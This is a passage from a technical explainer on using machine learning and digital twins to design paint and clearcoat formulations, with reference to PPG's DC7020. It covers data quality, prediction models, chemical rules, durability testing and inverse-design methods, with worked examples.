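Laboratories also differ in their equipment, weather and habits. A gloss meter might give 85 for a panel at an angle of 20 degrees and 93 for the same panel at 60, so a record that omits the angle is nearly useless. In *How digitalisation is turning coatings data into smarter R&D decisions* (López, 2026), Özlem Ünlü Işık, research director at the paint maker Kansai Altan, says experimental know-how used to stay within individual laboratories, teams or even researchers. Her company now shares old formulations and test results across its sites, which exposes differences between laboratories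 but doesn't remove them.

University of Chicago researchers had a similar problem with thin films deposited in a vacuum chamber. Small unrecorded variations, such as traces of gas, made results hard to repeat and added noise to the training data. Their automated system now starts each experiment with a thin calibration layer so the algorithm can adjust for the conditions of that run. A paint laboratory can do much the same by spraying a standard clearcoat beside each test panel. If the standard reads 90 in one laboratory and 87 in another, a test panel that reads 85 in the second laboratory is two units below the standard, not five.

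The names of raw materials change when a supplier rebrands or a paint maker adopts a new coding system. If the data identifies ingredients by product code, a new name splits one ingredient's history between two columns and leaves the model with less evidence about each. A supplier may also alter an ingredient and keep the name, so that two different materials share a column, which is harder to spot. The usual remedy is a master list that gives each material a permanent number and records its old names and the date of any change in composition. Descriptors also help, because a renamed resin still has the same molecular weight. An archive that goes back 100 years must contain many such changes, though PPG has not described how it handled them.

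Failed experiments that nobody recorded are the hardest gap to repair. Suppose every recorded clearcoat contains 0.1% to 0.3% catalyst and looks good, and that more catalyst makes it dry faster. A search for the fastest-drying clearcoat will then lead to 0.6%. A chemist may have tried that years ago, seen the film blister and thrown the panel away, but the model has no example of blistering, so it predicts a good finish. A database of products on sale would contain no failures, since every entry passed its specification. NAM describes PPG's database in terms of its products, while Knavish spoke of all its internal formulations, so it is unclear how many failures PPG's models learned from. The limits that PPG's chemists set on the models' suggestions may partly make up for missing failures.

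New experiments can supply the missing records of failures if the laboratory measures everything it makes. *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design* (2026) describes an automated system for paints that cool a surface by radiating heat. It prepares 96 mixtures in eight batches of 12 and deposits 384 spots, an average of four per mixture. It measures every spot, good or bad, and the repeated spots help estimate the random error. The method would need changes for car clearcoats, because the system drips the paint on instead of spraying it and measures only optical properties.

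### Whether to clean the data first

Coatings companies get conflicting advice about how much of this to fix before they start. European Coatings' *AI in coatings R&D* (2026), which draws on an article by the software company LabV, recommends organising the data first and warns that machine learning may otherwise just give unreliable or wrong answers faster. In a survey at one of the magazine's conferences, two thirds of respondents had trouble with data access and standardisation. Nick Talken, founder of the software company Albert Invent, says in European Coatings' *How AI Is Transforming Coatings R&D* (2026) that AI is only as valuable as the quality and accessibility of the data it uses. LabV and Albert Invent both sell software for laboratory data, so they stand to gain from this advice.

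Other vendors want companies to begin sooner. Dheev Arulmani of Valdera, which sells AI for finding raw materials, told the panel in PCI's article, "If you wait for the perfect dataset, you'll never start." Ken Kisner, also of Albert Invent, suggested recording today's experiments properly and sorting through the old ones over time. Paul Snowwhite, who runs the materials company Applied Molecules, said to start with good data, but he also thought that data from the last year or two mattered more than data from ten years ago, which would mean that a company could leave much of a century-old archive for later.

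Some evidence also supports working with small data sets. Erik Sapper, who teaches coatings science at California Polytechnic State University, told UL Prospector that the easiest gains come from "well-defined data sets" with limited existing data. Ansatz AI built its method to work with as few as 20 to 30 samples. Opdyke says the company makes up for the shortage by asking clients which chemical interactions control the result and building those into the model. Neither example shows that a small data set is enough when it is badly labelled.

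Whether a company should correct its records before using them depends mostly on the kind of error. Random errors average out as records accumulate. If single gloss readings scatter by about 4 units, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only $4/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.4. But if a gloss meter always reads 3 units low, the average of 100 readings will also be 3 units low. A company can therefore start with noisy measurements, but it should first correct the units, material names and differences between laboratories, because more data of the same kind won't fix them.

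PPG's approach was closer to the first, since it digitised its archive before launching the clearcoat, but it has not said how thoroughly it cleaned the records. Schwartz, Poerio and colleagues also worked from an existing archive in *Artificial intelligence for paints/coatings manufacturing*, training models on historical formula data from Axalta. A company that can't afford such a large project could start with one product line, such as refinish clearcoats, and have a few chemists who know those products check several hundred rows by hand.

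## Predicting how a formulation will perform

PPG has not published the equations inside its digital twins. Most models that estimate a coating's properties from its formula share one basic form, though:

$$y = f(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recipe, $z$ is the process (how the painter applied and baked the paint) and $y$ is a measured property such as gloss. The model learns the rule $f$ from past tests, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the measurement that the rule doesn't explain. For recipe A in the previous section, $x$ is now only the six ingredient shares, and the bake settings and film thickness belong to $z$.

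*Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design* points out that paints with nominally identical formulations can differ in structure and optical performance depending on the mixing order, stirring and drying, so the equation should include the process. If an archive lacks those details, their effects are included in $\varepsilon$ and look like random scatter.

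A digital twin of a whole clearcoat would need a rule for each property. In a review of coating design summarised by European Coatings, Le, Nguyen, Kaminski and colleagues list drying time, elasticity and corrosion resistance as typical outputs. Other properties can be calculated without machine learning. A computer can work out VOC content from the ingredients' weights and densities using the legal formula, and raw-material cost from a price list.

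Brad Budde, PPG's chief digital officer, says in an article for Coatings World that the twins help scientists "narrow down the most promising chemistries" before laboratory work starts, but that they don't replace physical testing.

### Training and testing

Training starts with a rough version of $f$. The software then adjusts the numbers inside it to make the average squared error over the $n$ past tests as small as possible:

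$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i, z_i)\bigr)^2$$

Squaring makes large misses expensive. One error of 6 gloss units counts as much as nine errors of 2.

A model with a small training error may still predict new recipes badly, because a flexible model can fit every row in the table, including the measurement scatter. This is called overfitting, and modellers detect it by keeping some recipes out of training. With 500 recipes, they might train on 400 and compare the predictions with the measurements for the other 100. If they can't spare 100, they can use cross-validation, which means splitting the table into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until they have tested on every part.

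The held-out recipes are a fair test only if nobody uses them to make choices. If a modeller tries 20 models and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to luck, so careful teams keep another set of recipes untouched until the end.

The usual measure of prediction error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and has the same units as the property. It can't fall to zero because repeat measurements of the same recipe vary. If gloss readings for one recipe have a standard deviation of 2 units, even a perfect model would typically miss a single reading by about 2 units.

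Whether an error is small enough depends on the specification. Suppose a clearcoat must reach a gloss of 88, and the model predicts 90 with a typical error of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing is about 75%. A real specification covers many properties, and a candidate with an independent 90% chance of passing each of ten tests has only a 35% chance of passing them all. A twin can therefore be useful for ranking candidates but unreliable for predicting whether a particular one will pass.

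### Trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks

A decision tree sorts recipes into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the catalyst is above 0.25%. It predicts that a new recipe will match the average result of the training recipes in its group. A single tree is crude, so modellers combine hundreds. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the recipes, and the forest averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the error left by the earlier ones. Tree ensembles need little data preparation and work well when a property changes suddenly at a threshold.

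A Gaussian process predicts from similarity. If two recipes differ only in their catalyst levels, $c$ and $c'$, a common formula for how closely their results should agree is

$$k(c, c') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(c - c')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the property and $\ell$ is the distance over which one result is informative about another. In *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition* (2024), the software learns a separate $\ell$ for each input. The attraction for a paint laboratory is that every prediction comes with an uncertainty.

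A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. It can represent almost any relationship, but it may have thousands of adjustable weights, so it can easily overfit a table with only a few hundred rows. Neural networks are among the methods coatings researchers use most often, according to European Coatings, but they aren't necessarily the best choice for a small table.

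The three methods can give similar predictions for familiar recipes but very different ones for unfamiliar recipes. In an invented data set, clearcoats with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% catalyst are touch-dry in 30, 22 and 18 minutes. The Gaussian process below assumes a spread of 6 minutes, an $\ell$ of 0.1 percentage points and 1 minute of measurement scatter. The neural network is very simple and joins the points with straight lines.

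| Model | Prediction at 0.27% catalyst | Prediction at 0.6% catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 18 min | 18 min |
| Gaussian process (95% range) | 18 ± 3 min | 23 ± 12 min |
| Neural network | 19 min | 6 min |

At 0.6%, the tree repeats the result from its last group. The Gaussian process has no data on similar recipes, so it returns to the overall average with a wide range. The network extends its last line and predicts six minutes. That prediction has no more data behind it than the other two, though it would excite a chemist looking for a fast clearcoat.

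No method consistently performs best in published comparisons on small data sets. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Tribological Properties of Epoxy Composite Coating*, tried six methods, and gradient boosting beat the other five, including the Gaussian process. But *Data‐Driven Materials Research and Development for Functional Coatings* describes a hard-coatings project in which gradient boosting overfitted. The team was working with 17 input variables and hardness data from 167 publications, and chose a random forest instead. With so little data, it makes sense to try two or three methods and put more effort into testing them.

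### How far to trust a single prediction

A model's average error doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. One remedy is to train several models and treat a prediction as less reliable when they disagree. *Machine Learning for Predicting the Viscosity of Binary Liquid Mixtures* does this for mixtures of two liquids, a much simpler problem than paint. The average error was 0.043 on a logarithmic scale, or about 10% if the logarithms are to base 10. It was 0.029 (about 7%) for the 80% of test cases where the models agreed well enough to count as reliable, which implies about 0.10 (26%) for the rest. A formulator could then measure viscosity only where the models disagree.

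Trees in a forest can also agree without evidence, which makes their agreement misleading. At 0.6% catalyst, most trees trained on the invented data would predict something near 18 minutes, because that is the nearest result they have. Modellers can check their uncertainty estimates on held-out recipes, where about 95% of the measurements should fall inside the 95% ranges. But if those recipes all resemble the training ones, the check won't show whether the estimates are reliable for unfamiliar recipes.

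### What the "laws of chemistry" could mean

Three textbook relationships show what chemical rules could add to a clearcoat model, although PPG may use different ones.

The simplest rule concerns the balance between hardener and resin. Each urethane link uses one isocyanate group from the hardener and one hydroxyl group from the resin, so the number of links can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. In recipe A, that is the resin's 0.200 moles of hydroxyl. With half the hardener, the maximum falls to 0.104 moles, and almost half the hydroxyl groups would be left unreacted. The film would probably stay soft and easy to dissolve. A model trained only on balanced recipes has no example of this failure, but a rule can exclude it without any data, such as one that rejects any candidate with an isocyanate-to-hydroxyl ratio outside 0.9 to 1.2.

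A limit on the weight ratio wouldn't work as well. *Time-Embedding Transformer-Based Remaining Lifetime Prediction of Organic Coatings* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on one epoxy primer that mixes at 2.5 parts to 1 by weight and another that mixes at 4 to 1. Both could be chemically balanced, because a gram of one hardener may carry more reactive groups than a gram of the other.

The second relationship is the Fox equation. It estimates $T_g$, the glass transition temperature at which a mixture softens:

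$$\frac{1}{T_g} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{T_{g,i}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight share of each component and the temperatures are in kelvin. A blend of 60% of a component at 330 K and 40% of one at 280 K gives

$$\frac{0.6}{330} + \frac{0.4}{280} \approx 0.00325, \qquad T_g \approx 308\ \text{K}$$

or 35°C. A plain weighted average gives 310 K, so in this case the equation adds little. It matters more when one component has a very low glass transition temperature, as solvents do. If 5% of the film is trapped solvent with an assumed $T_g$ of 150 K, the estimate drops to about 293 K, or 20°C. The film would then be on the edge of softness in an ordinary workshop, which is one reason why a clearcoat that skins over too early can stay soft.

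The Fox equation assumes that the components mix completely, and it does not account for the links that form during curing, which raise $T_g$, so it is only a starting point for a cured clearcoat. It also needs a $T_g$ for each component, which chemists may have to estimate. *Multiscale Prediction of Polymer Relaxation Dynamics via Computational and Data-Driven Methods* (2026) uses a Gaussian process for this, with data on 1,586 polymers whose measured $T_g$ values were all below 320 K. Its predictions are therefore risky to rely on for a new polymer whose $T_g$ might be higher.

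The third is the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a reaction, $k$, to temperature:

$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/RT}$$

$A$ is a constant for the reaction, $R$ is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $E_a$ is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds the reaction up. PPG's figures for DC7020 can serve as an illustration. If five minutes at 60°C and 60 minutes at 25°C give the same degree of cure, and evaporation plays no part, the reaction is 12 times as fast at 60°C. Then

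$$E_a = \frac{R \ln 12}{\dfrac{1}{298.15} - \dfrac{1}{333.15}} \approx 59\ \text{kJ/mol}$$

With that value, the law predicts a bake of about 10 minutes at 50°C, consistent with the rule of thumb that a reaction doubles in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The activation energy is 50 kJ/mol if "room temperature" means 20°C, but 91 kJ/mol if the film needs four hours at 25°C to cure as much as it does in five minutes in the oven. The law also sets no minimum bake time. At 100°C it predicts a bake of about 30 seconds, which is too short for the solvent to escape.

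### Combining rules with data

A modeller can use rules like these as extra inputs or as filters on the results. Another way is to let the rule make a first estimate and train the model on what is left over:

$$y = f_{\text{rule}}(x, z) + g(x, z) + \varepsilon$$

If the Arrhenius law predicts 10 minutes at 50°C and the laboratory measures 12, the correction $g$ is 2 minutes, perhaps because the solvent evaporates slowly. If $g$ is modelled with a Gaussian process, it shrinks towards zero far from the data. The prediction there returns to the Arrhenius law, which is usually a better guess than the average of old recipes.

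*Time-temperature superposition from multi-temperature chirp rheometry of thermorheologically simple materials* (2026) uses a Gaussian process with a built-in rule that heating certain materials changes how fast they respond to a force but not the pattern of the response. The study compares the temperature shifts this method gives for an amine-cured epoxy with those from existing software. The shifts probably reflect the material where the two agree, but depend on the method where they differ.

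A looser approach adds a penalty during training whenever a prediction breaks a rule. In a 2026 review of corrosion prediction, reported by European Coatings, Rojas-Valdivia and colleagues criticise common versions of this approach because the combined error adds quantities with inconsistent units. For a clearcoat, that would be like adding squared gloss units to squared grams, so the balance between them depends on an arbitrary weight. They also object that the models enforce conservation laws only partly. A penalty makes the model less likely to predict that matter appears from nowhere, but it doesn't prevent such predictions.

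PPG has experience with physics-based models. In 2020 it announced a project with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to simulate how a two-layer car coating flows and levels as it dries. The goal was to cure both layers in a single bake at a lower temperature, which could cut a factory paint line's energy use by up to 30%. No public account connects the project to the repair-shop clearcoat, though levelling matters for both coatings.

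### Accuracy in published studies

The closest published parallel to PPG's project comes from its rival Axalta. Schwartz and colleagues, three of them from Drexel University and three from Axalta, trained models on Axalta's historical formula data to predict a product's quality from its ingredients and process. They chose machine learning because it is hard to describe so many interacting ingredients with physical and chemical equations alone. They also discuss what machine-learning methods still need in order to capture these relationships better.

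Yan and colleagues report high accuracy on a narrower problem. They added sericite, a mica-like mineral, to an epoxy coating at five levels between 10% and 30% by weight, and varied the mineral's particle size and the load on the coating. Their gradient boosting model predicted friction with 93.7% accuracy and wear with 85.7%. Predicting wear at 22% sericite from results at 20% and 25% is much easier than predicting the gloss of a clearcoat with a different resin, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what PPG should expect from a mixed archive.

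The University of Tokyo team behind *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design* measured how accuracy improves with more data. Their neural network predicted the light absorption of a coating from seven ingredient volumes and two process settings. They trained it on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples and kept badly formed films in the data. The error fell as a power law:

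$$\text{error} \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by the same factor. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times the data would halve the error and a hundred times would quarter it. A laboratory could estimate $b$ from its first few hundred tests and then decide whether more are worth the money.

Collecting 10,000 samples would take much longer for car paint. The Tokyo system can produce and measure nearly 1,000 spots a day, while a laboratory spraying 20 panels a day would need 500 days. More data also doesn't make every input easier to predict. When the team ran the prediction in reverse, to recover the recipe and settings from the measured light, the error for the dripping speed barely fell even with 10,000 samples, because the speed had little effect on the light.

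### Why a random test split flatters a model

Paint recipes come in families, because chemists usually work by changing a recipe a little at a time. If each of 12 variants of one clearcoat is randomly assigned to the test set with a probability of 20%, the chance that a test recipe has none of its 11 relatives in the training set is $0.2^{11}$, or about one in 49 million. The model can score well by predicting nearly the same result for a test recipe as for a close relative, which doesn't help a chemist who wants something new.

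Automated experiments can have the same problem. The Tokyo team's 11,520 spots came from 2,880 mixtures, each used for four spots. Splitting the spots at random would nearly always put spots of the same mixture in both the training and test sets, so a fair test of new recipes has to keep all four spots of each mixture in the same set.

Salmikangas (2025), in *Predicting Tire Compound Properties Using Machine Learning*, shows how much the choice of test can affect a model's measured performance. Her thesis concerns tyre rubber, but the data resembled a paint laboratory's, with 86 samples from nine experiments. She used six methods to predict 11 properties, including hardness and cure time, from the amounts of each material. When she left out one sample at a time, the model could still learn from the rest of the same experiment, and kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the Gaussian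 process, gave promising results on average. Performance was poor when she instead left out a whole experiment at a time.

Salmikangas also scored whether the models ranked the samples correctly. This measure makes sense for product development, where a team may only need to know which ten candidates to mix first.

A company can make its own tests harder by holding out whole product families, or by training on recipes from before a certain date and testing on later ones. Testing by date is closest to the real task, because formulators use past recipes to predict how new ones will perform. Checking predictions against newly made samples is better still. *Machine Learning-Guided Design of MQ Silicone Resin Reinforced Addition-Curing Silicone Rubber* uses 55 data points from the literature and leave-one-out testing, then compares the model's predictions with measurements on eight rubbers made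 for the purpose. PPG's three passes out of four for DC7020 are also this stronger kind of evidence, though the company hasn't released the predicted and measured values.

### New raw materials

Predicting performance is harder for a formulation with a new resin than for one that uses a familiar resin in a new proportion. Salmikangas gave her models only the amounts of each material, so when she left out the only experiment that used a material, the model had no data on that material. Chemical descriptors reduce this problem. Citrine's *Materials Informatics for Coatings Formulations* (2023), a paper from a software vendor, recommends recording measured properties of the ingredients, such as how much oil a pigment absorbs.

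Descriptors don't capture every difference between ingredients. Two resins can have the same molecular weight and the same number of reactive groups, yet one may turn hazy when mixed with a particular additive while the other stays clear. The model can't predict the haze if nobody has tested that resin with that additive and no descriptor captures how well they mix. The Tokyo team, whose data covers one polymer and five pigments, warns that its models have limited ability to predict results for chemistries outside their data, very different compositions or untested processes.

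The cheapest way to improve predictions for a new material is often to test it. Testing ten panels with different amounts of the material in a familiar recipe may help more than adding another thousand old records that don't include it. If DC7020 contains no ingredient that was new to PPG, its performance was easier to predict, and the models' success is weaker evidence that they could predict how a new resin would perform.

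### Durability

A laboratory can measure drying time and gloss on the day it bakes a panel, so it can collect hundreds of results in a few weeks. Peeling, cracking and fading take years to appear. A company that wants ten-year results for a recipe it made in 2025 has to wait until 2035, and by then it may have changed the resin. The review *AI-Driven Polymeric Coatings* describes an industry with fragmented private databases, inconsistent test methods and little long-term field data.

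Laboratories speed up durability tests with heat, salt spray and strong ultraviolet light, but these don't accelerate every kind of damage equally. By the Arrhenius law, moving a panel from 25°C to 60°C makes a reaction with an activation energy of 59 kJ/mol about 12 times as fast, and one with 90 kJ/mol about 45 times as fast. Sixty days in the oven would then equal about two years at 25°C for the first reaction and more than seven for the second. A coating may also fail in the oven in a way it never would on a car. *Optimization and Evaluation of Accelerated Corrosion Tests Based on Mechanism Equivalence Principles* checks whether indoor and outdoor damage follow the same mechanism. Its data include gloss curves for a polyurethane coating on an escape hatch and in eight indoor test chambers.

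The cause of failure also varies with the place. A car in Arizona gets more sun than one in Scotland, which gets more rain and road salt. The recipe $x$ may be identical for both cars, but the conditions in $z$ include years of weather that nobody can specify in advance. *Studies on Mathematical Models of Wet Adhesion and Lifetime Prediction* attributes the difficulty of predicting a coating's lifetime mainly to complex failure mechanisms, and finds hardly any universal model across coatings and environments.

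Li and colleagues report some of the best figures for lifetime prediction. They exposed steel panels with three epoxy coatings to corrosive conditions for up to 414 days and monitored how well each coating resisted a small alternating current. A neural network trained on some panels then predicted the remaining life of others. In four representative cases, its errors ranged from 3.22% to 7.39%, or about 12 to 27 days for a coating that lasts a year.

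Li and colleagues got those figures by building a separate model for each combination of coating and environment and testing it on panels with the same coating in the same conditions. Each prediction also needed early measurements from the panel itself. The method could shorten a long test of a finished product, but it can't predict durability from a recipe alone, so it can't screen thousands of recipes that nobody has mixed.

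According to European Coatings, Rojas-Valdivia and colleagues also found that corrosion models in general are poorly tested on conditions outside their training data. They want decisions about inspection and maintenance to account for the uncertainty in a digital twin's predictions. Their own proposed framework is still untested. Car clearcoats differ from corrosion primers because sunlight does much of the damage to them, but they have a similar shortage of long-term results. At the end of 2026, the oldest repairs with DC7020 were less than two years old, so PPG can't yet have ten-year field results for it.

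## Generating and selecting new formulations

A prediction model estimates the properties of any recipe a chemist enters. Inverse design starts from the properties the chemist wants, such as those of a five-minute clearcoat, and searches for recipes that should have them.

*Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to find a recipe with the desired properties. In the first, a single model learns to turn a list of properties directly into a recipe. In the second, one program proposes recipes and a prediction model scores them. PPG says its team picks from thousands of generated formulas, which fits the second approach better.

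### From a brief to a shortlist

The first step is to turn the brief into numerical targets. DC7020 had to dry quickly, finish well and contain no Oxsol. PPG has not published its figures, but "dry quickly" could become a bake of at most five minutes at 60°C, and "finish well" could become a gloss of at least 88 plus a limit on orange peel. The search accounts only for qualities included in the targets, so leaving out pot life may lead to a clearcoat that sets in the spray gun.

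Next, the chemists decide which ingredients the program may use and how much of each. They can remove Oxsol without any prediction by leaving it off the list. Setting limits on amounts takes more judgement. PPG's Daniel Connor told Chemical Processing that his team tries to teach the model "some rational bounds to reduce the number of formulations". He didn't give examples, but a maximum for the catalyst would be an obvious one.

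Limits can also conflict. If a clearcoat must contain at least 50% resin solution, 25% hardener and 30% solvent, the minimums add up to 105% and no recipe qualifies. Leaving limits out is worse, because screening methods that ignore physics, manufacturing, supply and cost "rarely produce candidates that survive engineering review", as Venetos, Brown and colleagues (2026) write in *Citrine Informatics*. They work for Citrine, which sells software that handles such limits, but their point is hard to dispute.

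A program then generates recipes within the bounds, and the prediction model estimates the properties of each. Software discards the recipes that miss a requirement and ranks the rest. Chemists usually make the final choice, and may drop a high-ranking recipe because one ingredient is hard to buy or the recipe is nearly the same as the one above it. For DC7020, this process ended with the four formulas that Keith Moquin described. PPG hasn't said how similar they were. If they were nearly identical, they would tend to pass or fail together, and three passes would be weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

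### The size of the search

Suppose a laboratory stocks 50 ingredients and a clearcoat uses 10 of them. The number of possible sets is

$$\binom{50}{10} = \frac{50!}{10!\,40!} \approx 1.03 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 10 billion. With five dose levels for each ingredient, every set gives another 5¹⁰ recipes, for a total of about 10¹⁷. A computer that scored a million recipes a second would need about 3,200 years to get through them. If PPG's "thousands" means 10,000 formulas, that would be one in every 10 trillion, so it matters a great deal how the program picks them.

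This count is too high because the shares in a recipe must add up to 100%. Four ingredients that can each vary from 0 to 100% in steps of 10% give 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations, but only 286 of those add up to 100%. If no ingredient may exceed 50%, 146 remain.

Chemical knowledge shrinks the search far more. Suppose the 50 ingredients are 8 resins, 4 hardeners, 12 solvents, 4 catalysts and 22 additives, and every clearcoat uses one resin, one hardener, three solvents, one catalyst and four additives. That leaves 206 million sets of ingredients. If the chemists also give the additives standard doses, only six amounts vary, and the total falls to about 3.2 × 10¹² recipes, or 37 days of computing. If they also take the four additives from an existing product, 440 million recipes remain, and the computer finishes in about seven minutes.

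Doble's account of getting an answer within minutes is therefore believable for a search that chemists had already narrowed, though PPG hasn't disclosed how large its search was.

### Random sampling

The simplest generator picks ingredients and amounts at random from an ingredient list and within limits that the chemist supplies. It returns as many recipes as she asks for.

*Chemical Foundation Model Guided Design of High Ionic Conductivity Electrolyte Formulations* (Zohair, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM used this method to look for better battery electrolytes. An electrolyte is the liquid that carries charge inside a battery. It resembles a clearcoat because both are blends of known ingredients. The team trained a prediction model on 13,666 published conductivity measurements, then generated 100,000 recipes using only chemicals available in the laboratory. Each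 recipe had one salt at 5 to 15% and every solvent above 10%.

The model predicted that 3,351 of the recipes would conduct better than 10 millisiemens per centimetre, a level based on a standard lithium-ion electrolyte. The researchers made 16 of them, choosing those with the highest predictions for each of several salts so that one salt wouldn't fill the list. Seven of the 16 (44%) exceeded that level when measured. The researchers didn't test recipes chosen by chemists or at random for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the model improved the success rate.

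Random sampling fails when good recipes are rare. About 3% of the electrolytes passed the computer screen, which is a high pass rate. If only one recipe in 10 million met a clearcoat's specification, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 99% chance of containing none.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm uses the scores of earlier recipes to generate better ones. It starts with a random group of recipes, keeps the highest-scoring ones, combines pairs of them and makes small random changes to the results. It then discards any recipe that breaks the rules and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times.

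Combining two recipes usually upsets the total. Take two simplified clearcoats:

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Child | Child, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin solution | 50% | 46% | 50% | 47.6% |
| Hardener | 20% | 19% | 20% | 19.0% |
| Slow solvent | 20% | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Fast solvent | 10% | 25% | 25% | 23.8% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 105% | 100% (rounded) |

The child takes its resin and hardener from the first parent and its solvents from the second. Its shares add up to 105%, so the program divides each by 1.05. A random change might then replace the slow solvent with another or move 2% from one solvent to the other.

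Larrañaga, Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The Fuel Optimizer*, applied a genetic algorithm to jet fuel. They described each blend with five numbers identifying its components, from a list of 51, and five giving their proportions. A neural network trained on 2,508 simulated blends scored the candidates about a thousand times faster than the full engine simulation. The algorithm found thousands of blends that scored better than the training set's average, and its best blend beat the best in that set on every measure they tried. The researchers confirmed the winning blends with the original simulation but didn't burn any fuel, so the test shows only that the network approximates the simulation well.

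They also fixed one component in advance and let the algorithm choose the rest. *Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks* argues that existing methods can't hold some ingredients fixed while working out the others. That seems too broad, since a genetic algorithm or a random sampler can easily do this. The criticism applies better to models that generate whole recipes directly from targets. Holding an ingredient fixed is useful to a company like PPG, which sells the same hardeners for several clearcoats.

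A genetic algorithm can settle too early on one family of recipes. If every high-scoring recipe in the tenth round contains the same resin, only a random change can bring back a different one, because combining those recipes can't. Larger groups of recipes and more frequent random changes reduce this risk but require more scoring.

The scores can also come from laboratory tests. MIT researchers wanted blends of random heteropolymers (chains whose building blocks come in random order) that stabilise proteins. According to *Finding new plastics*, a trade article that quotes MIT, they first tried a prediction model, but it was inaccurate over such a large range of blends. They switched to a genetic algorithm that sent 96 recipes at a time to a robot, which can mix and test 700 blends a day. The abstract of *Autonomous discovery of functional random heteropolymer blends through evolutionary formulation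 optimization* reports blends that outperformed their individual components. A paint laboratory that sprays 20 panels a day would need almost five days for each round of 96, so a prediction model is attractive for clearcoats despite its errors.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder is a generative model with two halves. The first compresses each training recipe into a short code, and the second rebuilds the recipe from the code. Training also makes the codes follow a smooth probability distribution, so a new code drawn from that distribution should give a sensible recipe. In the conditional version, both halves also receive the recipe's properties, so the user can enter target properties along with a random code.

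The best-documented example is a study of concrete that predates PPG's project. In *Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers* (2022), Ge, Goodwin and colleagues trained a conditional autoencoder on 1,030 concrete mixes, each with seven ingredients. The model compressed each mix into a code of two numbers. They used it to generate 60,000 formulas for each of six curing times and had five mixes tested in a laboratory. All five exceeded their 28-day strength target within seven days and reached at least twice the target by day 28. Their estimated greenhouse gas emissions were about half those of comparable mixes.

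People still had to correct the recipes. The team cut every dose of superplasticiser, an additive that makes wet concrete flow, to a quarter of what the model had proposed, because the additive had changed since the training data was collected. The concrete supplier then reduced the fly ash from 339 to 100 pounds per cubic yard, partly because of limited supply and cold weather. Concrete twice as strong as its target does little harm in a floor slab, but a clearcoat with twice the intended viscosity might not spray, so paint would need greater accuracy.

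To train a diffusion model, software adds random noise to each recipe in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To generate a recipe, the model starts with random numbers and repeatedly removes noise. *Inverse Design of Inorganic Compounds with Generative AI* (2026) explains that the model can take the desired property into account during these steps, which steers the result towards the target.

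*Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design*, from the University of Tokyo, tests a diffusion model alongside a network that gives a single answer. Different recipes can produce the same result, and a network trained to minimise its average error may suggest a compromise between them. If resin A and resin B each make a good clearcoat, the compromise is half of each, and the two may not mix. A diffusion model can propose one recipe with A and another with B. In the tests, the single-answer network's suggestions bunched into narrow ranges when it had little training data, while the diffusion model's stayed more varied.

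The team set a demanding target, a paint that absorbs all infrared light above a wavelength of 6 micrometres and none below it. The diffusion model proposed recipes, the researchers removed those that their equipment couldn't make, and a second network ranked the rest, of which the team made ten. More training data brought the paints closer to the target, but none beat the best of the 11,520 paints already in the data.

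The best of 11,520 random paints is a harsh standard for ten attempts, and its score probably includes some lucky measurement error. Comparing the ten with the best of ten random paints would show more clearly what the model adds. Still, a paint maker wants a product that beats its existing ones, and this method didn't produce one. The Tokyo team says its diffusion model tends to stay within the range of recipes it learned from, so it shouldn't be treated as an unrestricted generator.

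### Language models

A language model writes a recipe as text. In *FormuLLA*, Okubena, Mohammed and Elbadawi (2026) trained four models on more than 1,400 formulations for 3D-printed medicines. The user enters a drug and its dose, such as 20% ciprofloxacin by weight. The model lists the other ingredients and their percentages, and predicts whether the mixture will print.

Llama 2 and T5-XL gave real ingredients in reasonable combinations that added up to 100%. BioGPT, which was trained on biomedical abstracts, invented ingredient names and sometimes listed the same ingredient twice. Software can catch both errors by checking names against a stock list and adding up the amounts. A missing essential ingredient is harder to detect in an otherwise plausible recipe. Some outputs lacked a lubricant, and the standard scores for generated text didn't reveal this because they measure similarity in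 wording. The researchers didn't make any of the recipes. Their largest models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Awan, Razzaq and Shahid (2025), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Against Bayesian Optimization for Constrained Multi-Objective Inverse Design*, modified language models to produce numbers instead of text and tested them on resin and concrete recipes. On the resin data, their best language model had an error of 1.21, compared with zero for the stronger of two conventional optimisers and 15.03 for the weaker one. This ranking is unreliable, though, because another score differs by a factor of more than five billion between the two optimisers on the same data, which suggests that the methods weren't measured on the same scale. They also list poor constraint enforcement as a weakness of language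 models, and cite earlier generative methods whose outputs met the constraints only 60 to 80% of the time.

### Why a mixture differs from a molecule

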